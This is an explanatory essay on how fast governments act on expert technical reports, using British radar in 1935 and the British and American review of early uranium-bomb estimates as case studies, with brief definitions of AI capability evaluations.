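# How quickly governments turn expert technical assessments into state programmes, and what speeds them

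## What counts as a response, and how its speed is measured

Historians have closely studied the well-known cases of governments acting on expert technical reports, but the speeds are hard to compare because writers choose different start and end points. Some reports lead to a funded programme within weeks, as happened with British radar in 1935, while others take years to do so and many lead to nothing. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes an American uranium effort that spent three years under a badly run committee with few resources before the government committed itself in earnest.

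An assessment is a written expert judgement, addressed to a government, of what a technology can do or soon will do. A physicist's memorandum to a ministry qualifies, but a journal article does not, even if a minister reads it. A state programme is an activity with government authority, money and a responsible organisation, so a minister's speech or a committee without a budget does not qualify.

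### Five dated events

Five events on the way from a report to a working technology usually leave a date in the records:

1. Delivery of the report: the assessment reaches an official who can act on it or pass it upwards.
2. Review: a review committee, meaning a body that checks the assessment before ministers or a president decide, gives its verdict.
3. Authorisation: someone with the power to commit the state decides that a programme shall go ahead.
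4. Release of money with a named organisation: a particular body can now hire people and buy equipment.
5. First working result: the programme produces something that does the job.

Unless otherwise stated, response time means the time from the delivery of an assessment to the authorisation of a programme. Economists who study how governments handle recessions similarly distinguish between the inside lag, which is the time a government takes to notice the problem and decide what to do, and the outside lag, which is the time before its decision has any effect.

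Research on medicine shows why the start and end points need to be fixed in advance. People in health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that were comparable. Three estimates came to 17 years but measured different things. One ran from original research to its use in practice, another ran from the discovery of a drug to its sale, and the third traced treatments for newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers.

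Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, split the research process at dated markers. They narrowed nearly 200 candidates to 11, looking for markers that had an unambiguous date, helped to explain delays and were easy to find in available information. The five events of a state response meet roughly the same criteria, although they are harder to find when a programme is secret. Hanney and colleagues also drew their stages as overlapping tracks instead of a straight line. The stages of a state response can overlap too, since a department may pay for early experiments out of an existing budget before anyone has authorised a programme.

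Suppose, with invented dates, that two governments receive similar reports on the same day.

| Event | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the report | 1 March 2001 | 1 March 2001 |
| Review | 22 March 2001 | 1 October 2001 |
| Authorisation | 5 April 2001 | 1 March 2002 |
| Release of money with a named organisation | 1 September 2002 | 1 April 2002 |
| First working result | 1 March 2009 | 1 March 2005 |

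Government A looks about ten times as fast as Government B at authorising a programme, taking five weeks against a year. But it takes 18 months to release money, against Government B's 13, and eight years to produce a first working result, against four. Which government looks faster therefore depends on the milestone chosen. The starting point can also mislead. If scientists in country A made the underlying discovery in 1991 and nobody wrote to the government for ten years, a measure that starts when the assessment is delivered will miss that delay.

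The American bomb programme is a real case of the same difficulty. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of nuclear fission to a working bomb, and divides them into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The minor commitment began in October 1939, when President Roosevelt received a warning letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard and the government set up a Uranium Committee. Ord dates the major commitment from September 1942, when the project got a new head and a high priority rating, which gave it earlier access to scarce materials. The response time was under a month if the minor commitment counts, and nearly three years if only the major one does. The spending suggests the longer answer, since the programme spent about $15 million before September 1942 and roughly $1.8 billion in the three years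 after. It makes sense to date both decisions and give the sum committed at each, because a small grant can be a real first step or a polite way of putting scientists off.

Many years can pass between a programme's authorisation and its first working result. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the most expensive American weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Some have postponed earlier milestones without changing their delivery dates, so a planned date is poor evidence of speed. Rushing the start can also cause delays later. The Pentagon has a fast track meant to take five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, and that programmes were reaching the end of the track without anything the forces could use.

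### Programmes that build, test, defend or restrain

States respond to a technology in different ways. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, built the atomic bomb. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models so that ministers know what the models can do. A defensive programme protects a country against a technology that others have, and a programme of restraint limits who may make, sell or use a technology.

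Programmes often mix these aims. The British state built radar, a new technology, to defend against another, the bomber. While the Allies were building the atomic bomb, they also tried to keep it from others. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, a rare material useful in reactors. By Ord's account, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war.

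The first working result depends on the aim. For a weapon, it is a device that goes off; for a testing body, a finished test whose findings reach someone in government; and for a defence, a system that copes with a realistic attack. Restraint is hard to date because success means that something did not happen. The practical marker is the day a rule first binds somebody or officials first refuse a licence.

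This limits the comparisons that are possible. A testing body needs staff, computers and access to the thing it tests, and it may produce findings within months, whereas a weapon may need new factories. Comparing how long AISI and the Manhattan Project took to produce their first results would therefore reveal little about which government listened better to its experts. Comparing their authorisation dates is fairer, though still imperfect, because a minister risks much less by approving a small team than a new industry.

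### Policy windows

The best-known explanation of why a government acts on an idea it ignored a year earlier comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking in Washington as three separate streams. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe each stream in *Multiple streams analysis*. In the problem stream, officials' attention shifts abruptly from one issue to another, often after a disaster or a sudden change in some indicator. In the policy stream, specialists revise their proposals for years, until they look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to colleagues. Many of these proposals began as answers to a different problem. The politics stream includes elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from interest groups, which determine whether people in power have the motive and opportunity to adopt a proposal.

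Major policy change needs a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a window. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are people who keep a proposal ready and push for it when a window opens.

The account implies fairly clearly that an expert assessment with a workable plan attached should do better than one that only warns of a problem, because attention moves quickly and proposals mature slowly. Cairney and Zahariadis go a little further, suggesting that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists.

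The theory explains much less about speed. Analysts tend to identify windows after the event, inferring that one was open if the programme went ahead and shut if it did not. Cairney and Zahariadis concede that scholars have not fully explained how to tell that a window has opened. Budgets and elections follow a schedule, but nobody can specify in advance how long a window will last after a disaster. Cairney and Zahariadis propose five hypotheses to make the theory testable, but these concern the chance that an issue will rise on the agenda or a proposal will find favour, and none predicts how long that will take.

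Kingdon's framework also has a gap. It deals with how issues reach the agenda but, as Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, leaves open why so many of them then fail to be adopted. Herweg and colleagues (2015) later split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which yields a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal has to survive vetoes and win enough party support. Øvald (2024) argued that the agenda window yields only a commitment, and that most of the bargaining follows it. Both versions help to explain a long delay between a favourable review and authorisation, but neither gives a rule for how long that delay should be.

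Secret technologies pose a further difficulty because assessments of them do not circulate widely. In Kingdon's account, specialists try out their ideas over lunch, in articles and at public hearings, and a wide community gradually improves them. A handful of people may decide what happens to a secret assessment, and any one of them can delay it.

### Ignored reports and mistaken programmes

A list of well-known cases will contain too many successes. Radar and the atomic bomb are famous because they worked, and historians seldom write about a report that an official filed and forgot.

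*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly studying only successful cases can mislead. Scholars of economic development had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all of them tightly controlled organised labour, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample it accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. The wider sample removed the evidence that had made the theory look convincing, though Geddes did not claim to have refuted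 it, since other factors might mask a real effect.

Studying only quick state programmes creates the same problem. Suppose each one had a scientific champion who could put a case to the head of government without going through departments. That would prove little until someone checked whether equally well-connected scientists had also championed proposals that governments refused.

A refusal has a date, but a report that the government never answers does not, and leaving such reports out makes governments look quicker than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem with studies that are never published. In one Australian survey that Morris and colleagues tabulate, the upper figure for the delay between ethical approval and publication is 5.7 years for studies with positive results and infinity for negative or inconclusive ones. An ignored assessment should likewise be recorded as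 still unanswered after a given number of years.

Mistaken programmes belong in the sample too, because a government can be both quick and wrong. The European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of early warnings of harm in 2001, and acknowledged that they did not cover false positives, where governments regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. Its second report, in 2013, examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear cases, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk. A hostile commentary on the site of the Cambridge Network, a British business group, objects that the count was low largely because of how the report defined a false positive. The report counted a case only if a government had already taken preventive action and the authors had high confidence that the risk was low. The objection has some force, since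 a programme against a threat that nobody properly measured would not appear among the four. Four in 88 is therefore a weak guide to how often governments act on a mistaken assessment.

### Terms from nuclear physics and AI

Several of the historical cases involve uranium fission, which the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938. Fission happens when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes the nucleus of an atom and splits it, releasing energy. Each split also releases more neutrons, and if on average more than one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction multiplies in a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction; in a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface.

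Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope suited to a bomb, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by their small difference in weight. This separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, by Ord's figures. Early estimates of the critical mass differed enormously. The French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of 44 tons in May 1939, while Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain in February 1940, calculated "a pound or two" for fairly pure uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235, which was much more than it needed.

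Uranium-238 can also be used to make material for a bomb. Inside a reactor, which runs a controlled chain reaction, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it without isotope separation. But a plutonium bomb is much harder to design, because explosives have to squeeze the plutonium inwards very fast and very evenly.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label passes to newer models as they appear. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Testers give the model tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and score its attempts. The score depends partly on those tools and on how many tries the testers allow, so a model that scores poorly might do better with better tools or more tries. Scores become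 an assessment only when somebody writes down what they imply and sends that judgement to a government.

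## British radar in 1935 and the value of a cheap test

British radar is the usual example of a government acting quickly on a scientific report. On 12 February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory at Slough, sent the Air Ministry a memorandum on detecting aircraft by radio. A field test followed within two weeks and the first funding within about two months. But Britain had no round-the-clock radar watch on its coast until the spring of 1939.

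### A warning, a committee and a death ray

In the early 1930s British air defence relied on hearing bombers approach. The army was experimenting with acoustic mirrors, huge concrete dishes that focused engine noise on microphones, but the results were disappointing. Bombers had doubled their speed since 1918, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history, so fighters had to take off while the raiders were still out at sea. Without earlier warning, the Royal Air Force (RAF) would have had to keep fighters constantly on patrol, which would soon have exhausted its squadrons. In a 1934 exercise, well over half the bombers reached their targets unopposed, although the defenders knew the routes in advance.

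That figure comes from Purbeck Radar, a museum trust, which also describes the accident that started the search for something better. A passing milk cart ruined a demonstration of an acoustic mirror for Hugh Dowding, the air marshal responsible for research at the Air Ministry. A. P. Rowe, a ministry official, then read all the ministry's files on air defence and warned his superior, Harry Wimperis, that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless science produced a new method. Rowe had no solution to offer, but Wimperis had a committee approved within five months, according to Bournemouth University's oral history project on radar.

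The Tizard Committee, chaired by the chemist Henry Tizard, first met on 28 January 1935. Its other members were the physiologist A. V. Hill, the physicist Patrick Blackett, and Wimperis and Rowe, who both worked for the ministry that would have to pay for any proposal.

By then Wimperis had already asked Watson-Watt about a "death ray". Jon Bushell, writing from the Royal Society's archives, quotes him asking about "structural damage or functional derangement in enemy aircraft or their crews". Watson-Watt passed the question to his assistant Arnold Wilkins, who found the idea hopeless because heating a pilot's body by 2°C would have taken a transmitter of about 5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Focusing the beam would have reduced the power needed, but engineers of the time still could not have built the transmitter.

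Wilkins also noticed that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to pick up. UKSSDC's *1935*, a page by a British scientific data centre, records that Watson-Watt told the ministry he was turning to the "still difficult, but less unpromising" problem of radio detection. The committee heard about this at its first meeting and told Rowe to get figures.

### How much energy an aircraft sends back

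Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, reconstructed the calculation behind the memorandum. A radio wave that meets a metal wing drives a small alternating current along it, and this current sends out a new wave. The effect is strongest when the wingspan is half the wavelength. A night bomber of the period had a wingspan of about 25 metres, so Wilkins assumed a wavelength of 50 metres and treated the wing as a simple aerial.

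He placed the imaginary bomber 6 kilometres up and 6 kilometres away along the ground, so it was about 8.5 kilometres away in a straight line. A simple aerial carrying a current of *I* amperes produces a field of 60*I*/*r* volts per metre at a distance of *r* metres. If the aerial stands at the right height, about 18 metres here, the reflection from the ground doubles the field at the aircraft. Each ampere in the transmitting aerial therefore produces a field of 120/8,500, or about 0.014, volts per metre at the bomber.

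That field drives a current of about 1.5 thousandths of an ampere in the wing. The wing radiates in turn, and after its wave travels 8.5 kilometres back to the ground, the field is about 15 millionths of a volt per metre, roughly a thousandth of the field that reached the aircraft. Short-wave broadcasting stations already put about 15 amperes into their aerials, which would raise the returning field to about 230 millionths. After a generous allowance for losses, Watson-Watt told the ministry to expect about 100 millionths, which ordinary receivers of the day could detect.

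On Austin's figures, the transmitter would radiate roughly 16 kilowatts and the wing would re-radiate only about 0.04 watts. The death ray failed because it had to deliver a great deal of energy to the aircraft, whereas detection needed only enough returning energy to stand out from the receiver's background noise.

Watson-Watt admitted that he was nervous about an error of a factor of ten, but added that "even that would not be fatal". If the echo had been ten times weaker than Wilkins calculated, the range would have shrunk to about a third, which would still have been useful. This is because the signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo's field falls roughly with the square of the distance.

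The calculation relied on a shaky assumption, that an approaching bomber behaves like a simple aerial half a wavelength long. Neale (1985) explains in *The Chain Home radar system* that engineers later abandoned this idea. In 1935 almost nobody knew how strongly real aircraft reflected radio waves, and a field test could settle that question when arithmetic could not.

### The Daventry experiment

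The committee received the memorandum very favourably, and Wimperis asked Dowding for £10,000 to investigate. Dowding was interested but, according to Purbeck Radar, wanted a simple practical demonstration before he committed scarce money. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* also describes the grant as conditional on a successful test. Austin writes that Dowding provided the £10,000 before the test, to start the experiments, but agrees that officials wanted a demonstration before taking further action.

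Wilkins proposed using the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry, in the English Midlands, which was already transmitting about 10 kilowatts at a wavelength close to the one in his calculation. The RAF lent a Heyford bomber. The researchers put a receiver from their laboratory in a van, connected it to aerials strung between wooden poles, and parked in a field a few kilometres from the station.

The main difficulty was that the signal coming straight from the transmitter was far stronger than any echo. Watson-Watt and Wilkins adjusted the receiver so that the direct signal almost cancelled itself out, which let the echo move a spot on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. As the aircraft flew along, the length of the echo's path changed, so the echo drifted in and out of step with what remained of the direct signal and the spot rose and fell.

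On the morning of 26 February the pilot, who did not know the purpose of the flight, flew the first run too far east of the agreed route, and the screen showed nothing. On the next two runs the observers saw what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating", according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). They estimated they had followed the bomber for about 8 miles.

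Rowe watched the test and reported to the committee. *Radar Personalities*, on the radar history site Radar Pages, quotes his verdict that the reflection was "beyond doubt" but that accurate location "remains to be shown". His caution was justified, because the BBC station transmitted continuously, so the observers could not time an echo and had no direct way to measure the aircraft's distance. To measure distance, Watson-Watt's memorandum proposed sending short pulses and timing their return, a method his laboratory already used to find the height of electrically charged layers in the upper atmosphere.

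### Weeks for the first money, years for the system

The Treasury released £12,300 for the secret programme on 13 April, according to Bawdsey Radar's *On This Day* (2025), although most accounts give the first grant as £10,000. A small team moved to Orfordness, an isolated strip of the Suffolk coast, under the pretext of studying the upper atmosphere. Radar Pages says the team left two weeks after the test, but it also says they detected their first clear echo on 17 June, five weeks after arriving. That puts their arrival in mid-May, which agrees with the starting date of 13 May given by Watson-Watt (1945), in *British Radar in WW2*.

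That first echo came from a flying boat 27 kilometres away. By July the range had reached about 64 kilometres, and on 24 July the team tracked a target aircraft and also detected three others that were not part of the trial. By the end of the year they could detect aircraft at about 100 kilometres and measure direction and height as well as distance.

Watson-Watt sent the ministry a second proposal on 9 September, for a network of coastal stations, as Bawdsey Radar's *On this Day* (2024) notes. In December the Treasury agreed to pay for five stations covering the approaches to London. The amount is uncertain, because Bournemouth University's *Work at Bawdsey Manor* gives £1 million but describes it as money for continuing the research, and other accounts of the five stations give no total. *RAF Bawdsey, Bawdsey, Suffolk* (Thomas, 1995) records that the ministry paid £24,000 for Bawdsey Manor,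 the country house that became the research centre and first station, and £2,400 for each of two wooden receiver towers there.

Progress then slowed. During an air exercise in September 1936 the transmitter at Bawdsey failed to work properly, and the team had to use the one at Orfordness. An exercise with three stations in 1937 went much better, and in August the government ordered twenty more, according to Radar Pages. The network, which became known as Chain Home, began a 24-hour watch on Good Friday 1939, with 15 stations by Thomas's count and 20 by Austin's. Counts for the outbreak of war range from 19 to about 25, perhaps because some writers include stations that others regard as unfinished.

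| Event | Date | Time since the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the memorandum | 12 February 1935 | – |
| Review: the Daventry experiment | 26 February 1935 | 2 weeks |
| Authorisation and release of money for experiments | By 13 April 1935 | 2 months |
| First clear echo at Orfordness | 17 June 1935 | 4 months |
| Authorisation of five stations | December 1935 | 10 months |
| Authorisation of twenty more | August 1937 | 2½ years |
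| First station fully operational | 24 September 1937 | 2 years 7 months |
| Chain on 24-hour watch | 7 April 1939 | 4 years 2 months |

The government was famously quick to make the small first decision, but it took ten months to commit to stations that could provide any defence, and two and a half years to order most of the chain. The idea was also older than the memorandum. Watson-Watt wrote that all the elements of a radio system existed well before 1934, and that quite a number of people had considered such a system and rejected it as impractical.

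### Why the test moved the decision

Some writers doubt that the experiment was scientifically necessary. Radar Pages' *Oral History* says that the relevant facts were already well known in 1935 and suggests that the test may have served only to convince "some bureaucrat who held the purse strings". Neale replies that Wilkins's figures, which were almost the only quantitative estimates anyone had, needed checking. Neale has the better case, given how little was known about reflections from aircraft. But the two views are compatible, since whoever controlled the £10,000 had good reason to doubt a calculation that its sponsor thought might be out by a factor of ten.

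Dowding had said beforehand what would satisfy him, so a successful test answered his objection and left him little reason to ask for more. The test was also very cheap, because the transmitter and receiver already existed and the RAF supplied one aircraft for a morning. If the test had required building a transmitter first, Dowding would have had to spend much of the money before he knew whether the spending was justified.

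Cheap tests can also mislead. If the pilot had made only one run, the observers would have seen a blank screen and might have reported that the idea did not work. The milk cart had similarly made the acoustic mirror look like a failure, though that method really was poor. A quick demonstration with borrowed equipment is good evidence when it succeeds, but it may fail because of the equipment or bad luck. The organisers at Daventry sensibly allowed for several passes.

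A success at Daventry could justify spending £10,000, but not building a chain of stations. The larger sums came after stronger evidence, with the five stations following the results at Orfordness and the twenty following the 1937 exercise. But officials did not always wait for proof. Churchill later wrote, in a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Radar Stations*, that by the autumn of 1937 planners had rewritten Britain's air defences on the assumption that the "still unproven" radar would work.

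Fear of bombing made officials more willing to take such risks. Watson-Watt thought they would have rejected his system in almost any other circumstances because of its low engineering efficiency: the returning echo carried barely more than one part in a billion billion of the transmitted energy. The Daventry experiment persuaded people who badly wanted a defence against bombers, and it might have had much less effect in 1925.

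### Biggin Hill and the waiting user

Once a bomber has been detected, someone still has to work out where it is going and direct a fighter to meet it. The RAF began practising this before it had radar to practise with. On 13 July 1936 Tizard asked the deputy chief of the air staff for trials, which began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. He wanted to know how long fighters would take to intercept a bomber if they received its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast.

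Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* gives the fullest account of the interception trials. At first the bombers flew straight, at an agreed height and from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could change course at will, controllers had to keep recalculating, and the fighters sometimes missed them altogether. The controllers improved with practice, and by April 1937, in 17 of 20 experiments, they were bringing fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing its height, speed and course. No radar had been available for the trials up to that point.

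Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who organised the trials, and she wants to correct a story that gives Dowding most of the credit. Her judgements of the two men need some caution for that reason, but the dates and results come largely from letters and official records. They show that the RAF was developing a way to use radar while engineers were still building the stations, so it did not have to start in 1939. But Dowding, who took over Fighter Command in July 1936, complained more than once that the ministry was arranging trials without him, and Churchill's adviser Frederick Lindemann pressed for aerial mines instead.

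Several radar stations might each report a slightly different position for the same raid. In 1937 a group at Bawdsey worked with the RAF to develop a "filter room", where staff compared the reports and passed a single picture to the people controlling the fighters. Fighter Command's own filter room took over in November 1938.

### What Britain owed to its air defence organisation

Other countries, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, were also working on radio detection, according to Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*, a review of Louis Brown's history of the subject. The review suggests that who invented radar matters less than who made it into a useful weapon. Air of Authority, a site on RAF history, describes the British equipment as in many ways inferior to the German but better organised. If that is right, Britain's advantage in 1940 came from organisation rather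 than from a better report or better electronics.

In December 1941 an American radar plotted the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, but the plots led to no warning because, according to Radar Pages, there was no effective system for assessing them and reporting the results. The Americans had nothing like the filter room and fighter control that the RAF had built around the detection Watson-Watt promised in 1935.

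Much of the British organisation was also older than radar. The government set up an air defence command for London after German bombers attacked the city in 1917, and in 1925 it formed the Observer Corps, whose members watched for aircraft and reported them. Radar gave this system the early warning it lacked. The four years between the memorandum and the continuous watch therefore exclude much earlier work. A government without this system might have released £10,000 just as quickly after receiving the same memorandum in 1935 and still had no working defence by 1939.

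These comparisons explain the usefulness of British radar more convincingly than the speed with which the government approved it. A fair comparison of speed would need the dates when German, Japanese and Dutch officials first received similar proposals and first paid for them. A more direct explanation for the two weeks between memorandum and test is that Wimperis and Rowe sat on the committee that judged the idea and also worked in the ministry that could arrange a flight.

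Night defence took longer, even though the government, the scientists and the threat were the same. The Biggin Hill trials convinced Tizard that ground control could guide fighters to mass raids by day but not to scattered bombers at night. At night, a pilot needed a radar set in his own aircraft for the last few miles. Watson-Watt's team started work on one in 1936. The transmitter had to be small enough for an aircraft to carry and use a much shorter wavelength. A crude set detected other aircraft in autumn 1937, but the RAF did not have an effective one until 1941, after German bombers had been attacking British cities at night for months.

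## How review committees handled the same uranium evidence in London and Washington

The Daventry experiment needed one bomber and some borrowed equipment. No comparable test of a uranium bomb was possible, because uranium-235 does not explode below its critical mass, and in 1940 physicists had separated only minute samples. Governments therefore had to rely on committees of scientists, who could check the calculations and measure the quantities used in them.

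British and American committees worked from much the same physics, most of which had appeared in journals. In July 1941 the British committee recommended building a bomb, 16 months after two physicists proposed one in a memorandum. The United States had a presidential committee on uranium from October 1939, but an American review committee first made a similar recommendation in November 1941, after its members had received the British findings.

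### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Around February 1940 Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee at the University of Birmingham, what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass the previous autumn but had put no numbers into it, according to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025). They then estimated the numbers, and by March they had written a three-page summary in plain language and seven pages of physics.

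*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) explains why earlier ideas for a bomb would fail. Most relied on slow neutrons, which uranium-235 absorbs more readily. But slowing a neutron down and waiting for it to hit a nucleus takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time the uranium would heat up, burst its container and expand until the neutrons escaped, so the explosion would be no more powerful than that of ordinary explosives.

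In pure uranium-235 the neutrons would not need slowing. A fast neutron would reach the next nucleus in under three billionths of a second and split it, releasing about two more neutrons. At that rate the reaction could double eighty times in less than a millionth of a second, growing from one nucleus to roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

The size of the bomb depended on how far a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. Physicists express the chance of a hit as a cross-section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns in modern units), which meant that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before a collision. They also assumed that nearly every collision would cause fission and that each fission would release 2.3 neutrons. With these values, Peierls's formula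 gave a critical radius of 0.8 times the average distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

Frisch and Peierls also estimated the energy released before the uranium flew apart. For a bomb of about 5 kilograms, their formula gives the equivalent of roughly 10,000 tons of explosive. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) finds this within a factor of about two of both bombs used in 1945. Many reprints of the memorandum contain a copying error that makes the figure a hundred times larger. The summary for officials gave a much more cautious 1,000 tons of dynamite, and they added that the blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They saw no effective defence except the threat to reply with a similar bomb.

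### A critical mass 77 times too small

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 at 600 grams, but it is about 46 kilograms. Mark Chadwick (2021) explains in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* that their main mistake was the fission cross-section, for which the best modern value is 1.2 barns. He suspects they were influenced by a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns, which covered every kind of collision with natural uranium, including those in which the neutron merely bounces off. That total would have been a sensible guide if nearly every collision with uranium-235 caused fission, as they assumed.

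Historians of physics disagree about how serious this lapse was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls two of the assumptions physically wrong, because the memorandum ignored the known scattering of neutrons and used a fission cross-section twenty times the value known in 1940. Pearson's *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the choice was not unreasonable at the time. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) also judges the analysis fundamentally sound despite the bad estimate.

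Published measurements by the American physicist Merle Tuve implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns, but Frisch and Peierls apparently overlooked them. Tuve's value was about three times too low, so using it would have made a bomb look harder to build than it was. Because the evidence was so poor, the sensible response was to measure the cross-section again.

The conclusion held because it did not depend on the exact mass. An aircraft could carry 46 kilograms as easily as 600 grams, but not Perrin's 44 tons. Frisch and Peierls needed to be right only that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would produce a violent explosion, and that the quantity needed was less than about a ton.

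Their underestimate of the critical mass mattered much more for the factory. They proposed separating the uranium by thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope collects near the hot surface of a tube, and estimated that 100,000 tubes would yield 100 grams a day. That would supply a one-kilogram bomb every ten days, but a single critical mass of 46 kilograms would take 15 months. The method also turned out to be unusable with uranium hexafluoride, the gas they intended to use. The low estimate may well have helped the memorandum get a hearing, since an accurate one would have made the bomb look like a postwar project.

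### The MAUD Committee's experiments

Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to their head of department, Mark Oliphant, who sent it to Henry Tizard. Tizard, whose committee had backed radar, doubted that uranium had any practical use but recommended a new committee to investigate it. The new committee first met on 10 April 1940, according to Ptak, a science bookseller who reprints both the memorandum and the committee's report. In *The British Mission*, Fakley (1983) calls the official response surprisingly rapid, given how sceptical officials had been.

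George Thomson chaired what became the MAUD Committee. The name came from a telegram in which Niels Bohr mentioned Maud Ray Kent, his children's former governess. The British mistook her name for a coded reference to uranium or radium. The other early members were Oliphant, Patrick Blackett, John Cockcroft, Philip Moon and James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the committee because they were refugees, but they advised it as consultants.

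Several members had university laboratories, so they could test figures they doubted. James Chadwick saw that the 10-barn figure was far above Tuve's result, which he suspected was too low. Before August 1940, Frisch and a colleague, Ernest Titterton, measured the cross-section at Birmingham and got 2.3 barns. They could not get a useful sample of pure uranium-235, so they used natural uranium and neutrons with too little energy to split uranium-238, which meant that any fission they saw had to come from uranium-235. That autumn Chadwick, Frisch and others used the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at Liverpool and found values between 1.5 and 2.1 barns, depending on the neutrons' energy.

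By summer 1941 the committee had replaced the 600 grams with a range. The table gives the main numbers that Mark Chadwick compiled.

| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD Committee, most likely | 2 | 3 | 9 kg |
| MAUD Committee, pessimistic | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 kg |
| Modern value | 1.2 | 2.6 | 46 kg |

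Small changes in the inputs make a large difference to the critical mass. A smaller cross-section lets neutrons travel further before they hit a nucleus, which increases the critical radius, and the mass grows with the cube of that radius. The committee's pessimistic figure for the mass proved very nearly right, and it was still light enough for a bomber to carry.

At Oxford, Franz Simon worked on separating uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion. When uranium hexafluoride gas passes through a very fine mesh, molecules containing uranium-235 get through slightly faster because they are lighter. Each pass changes the mixture only a little, so a plant needs many stages. In December 1940 Simon told the committee that a plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million. His group finished a half-scale model of a single stage in April 1941, and in May the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers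 took a contract to design a 20-stage plant, according to the Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*.

Through James Chadwick, the committee also asked the physicist G. I. Taylor how much damage the energy would do. His answer went to the committee on 19 May 1941. Taylor assumed that a uranium bomb would be 50 to 75 per cent less efficient than ordinary explosive at producing a blast wave, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*.

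Cambridge physicists studied chain reactions with slow neutrons and suggested plutonium as an alternative material for a bomb. The committee gave this idea low priority, partly because it looked expensive and partly because the British did not know how far American work on plutonium had gone. In its report, the committee favoured gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium and the other separation methods. This gave ministers a single scheme to approve, but the Americans later made bombs using two of the dismissed options, plutonium and electromagnetic separation.

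### The report of July 1941

The MAUD Committee approved two reports on 15 July 1941, one on uranium as a source of power and one on a bomb. In the bomb report, the committee admitted that it had started with "more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941), but it now considered a bomb practicable and recommended continuing the work at the highest priority. The table compares the bomb report's main figures with the American results of 1945.

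| | MAUD report, July 1941 | American wartime result |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in each bomb | 25 pounds (11 kg) | 64 kg at Hiroshima |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons at Hiroshima |
| Cost of a separation plant | £5 million, for three bombs a month | Roughly $500 million for gaseous diffusion |
| Date of readiness | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | Summer 1945 |

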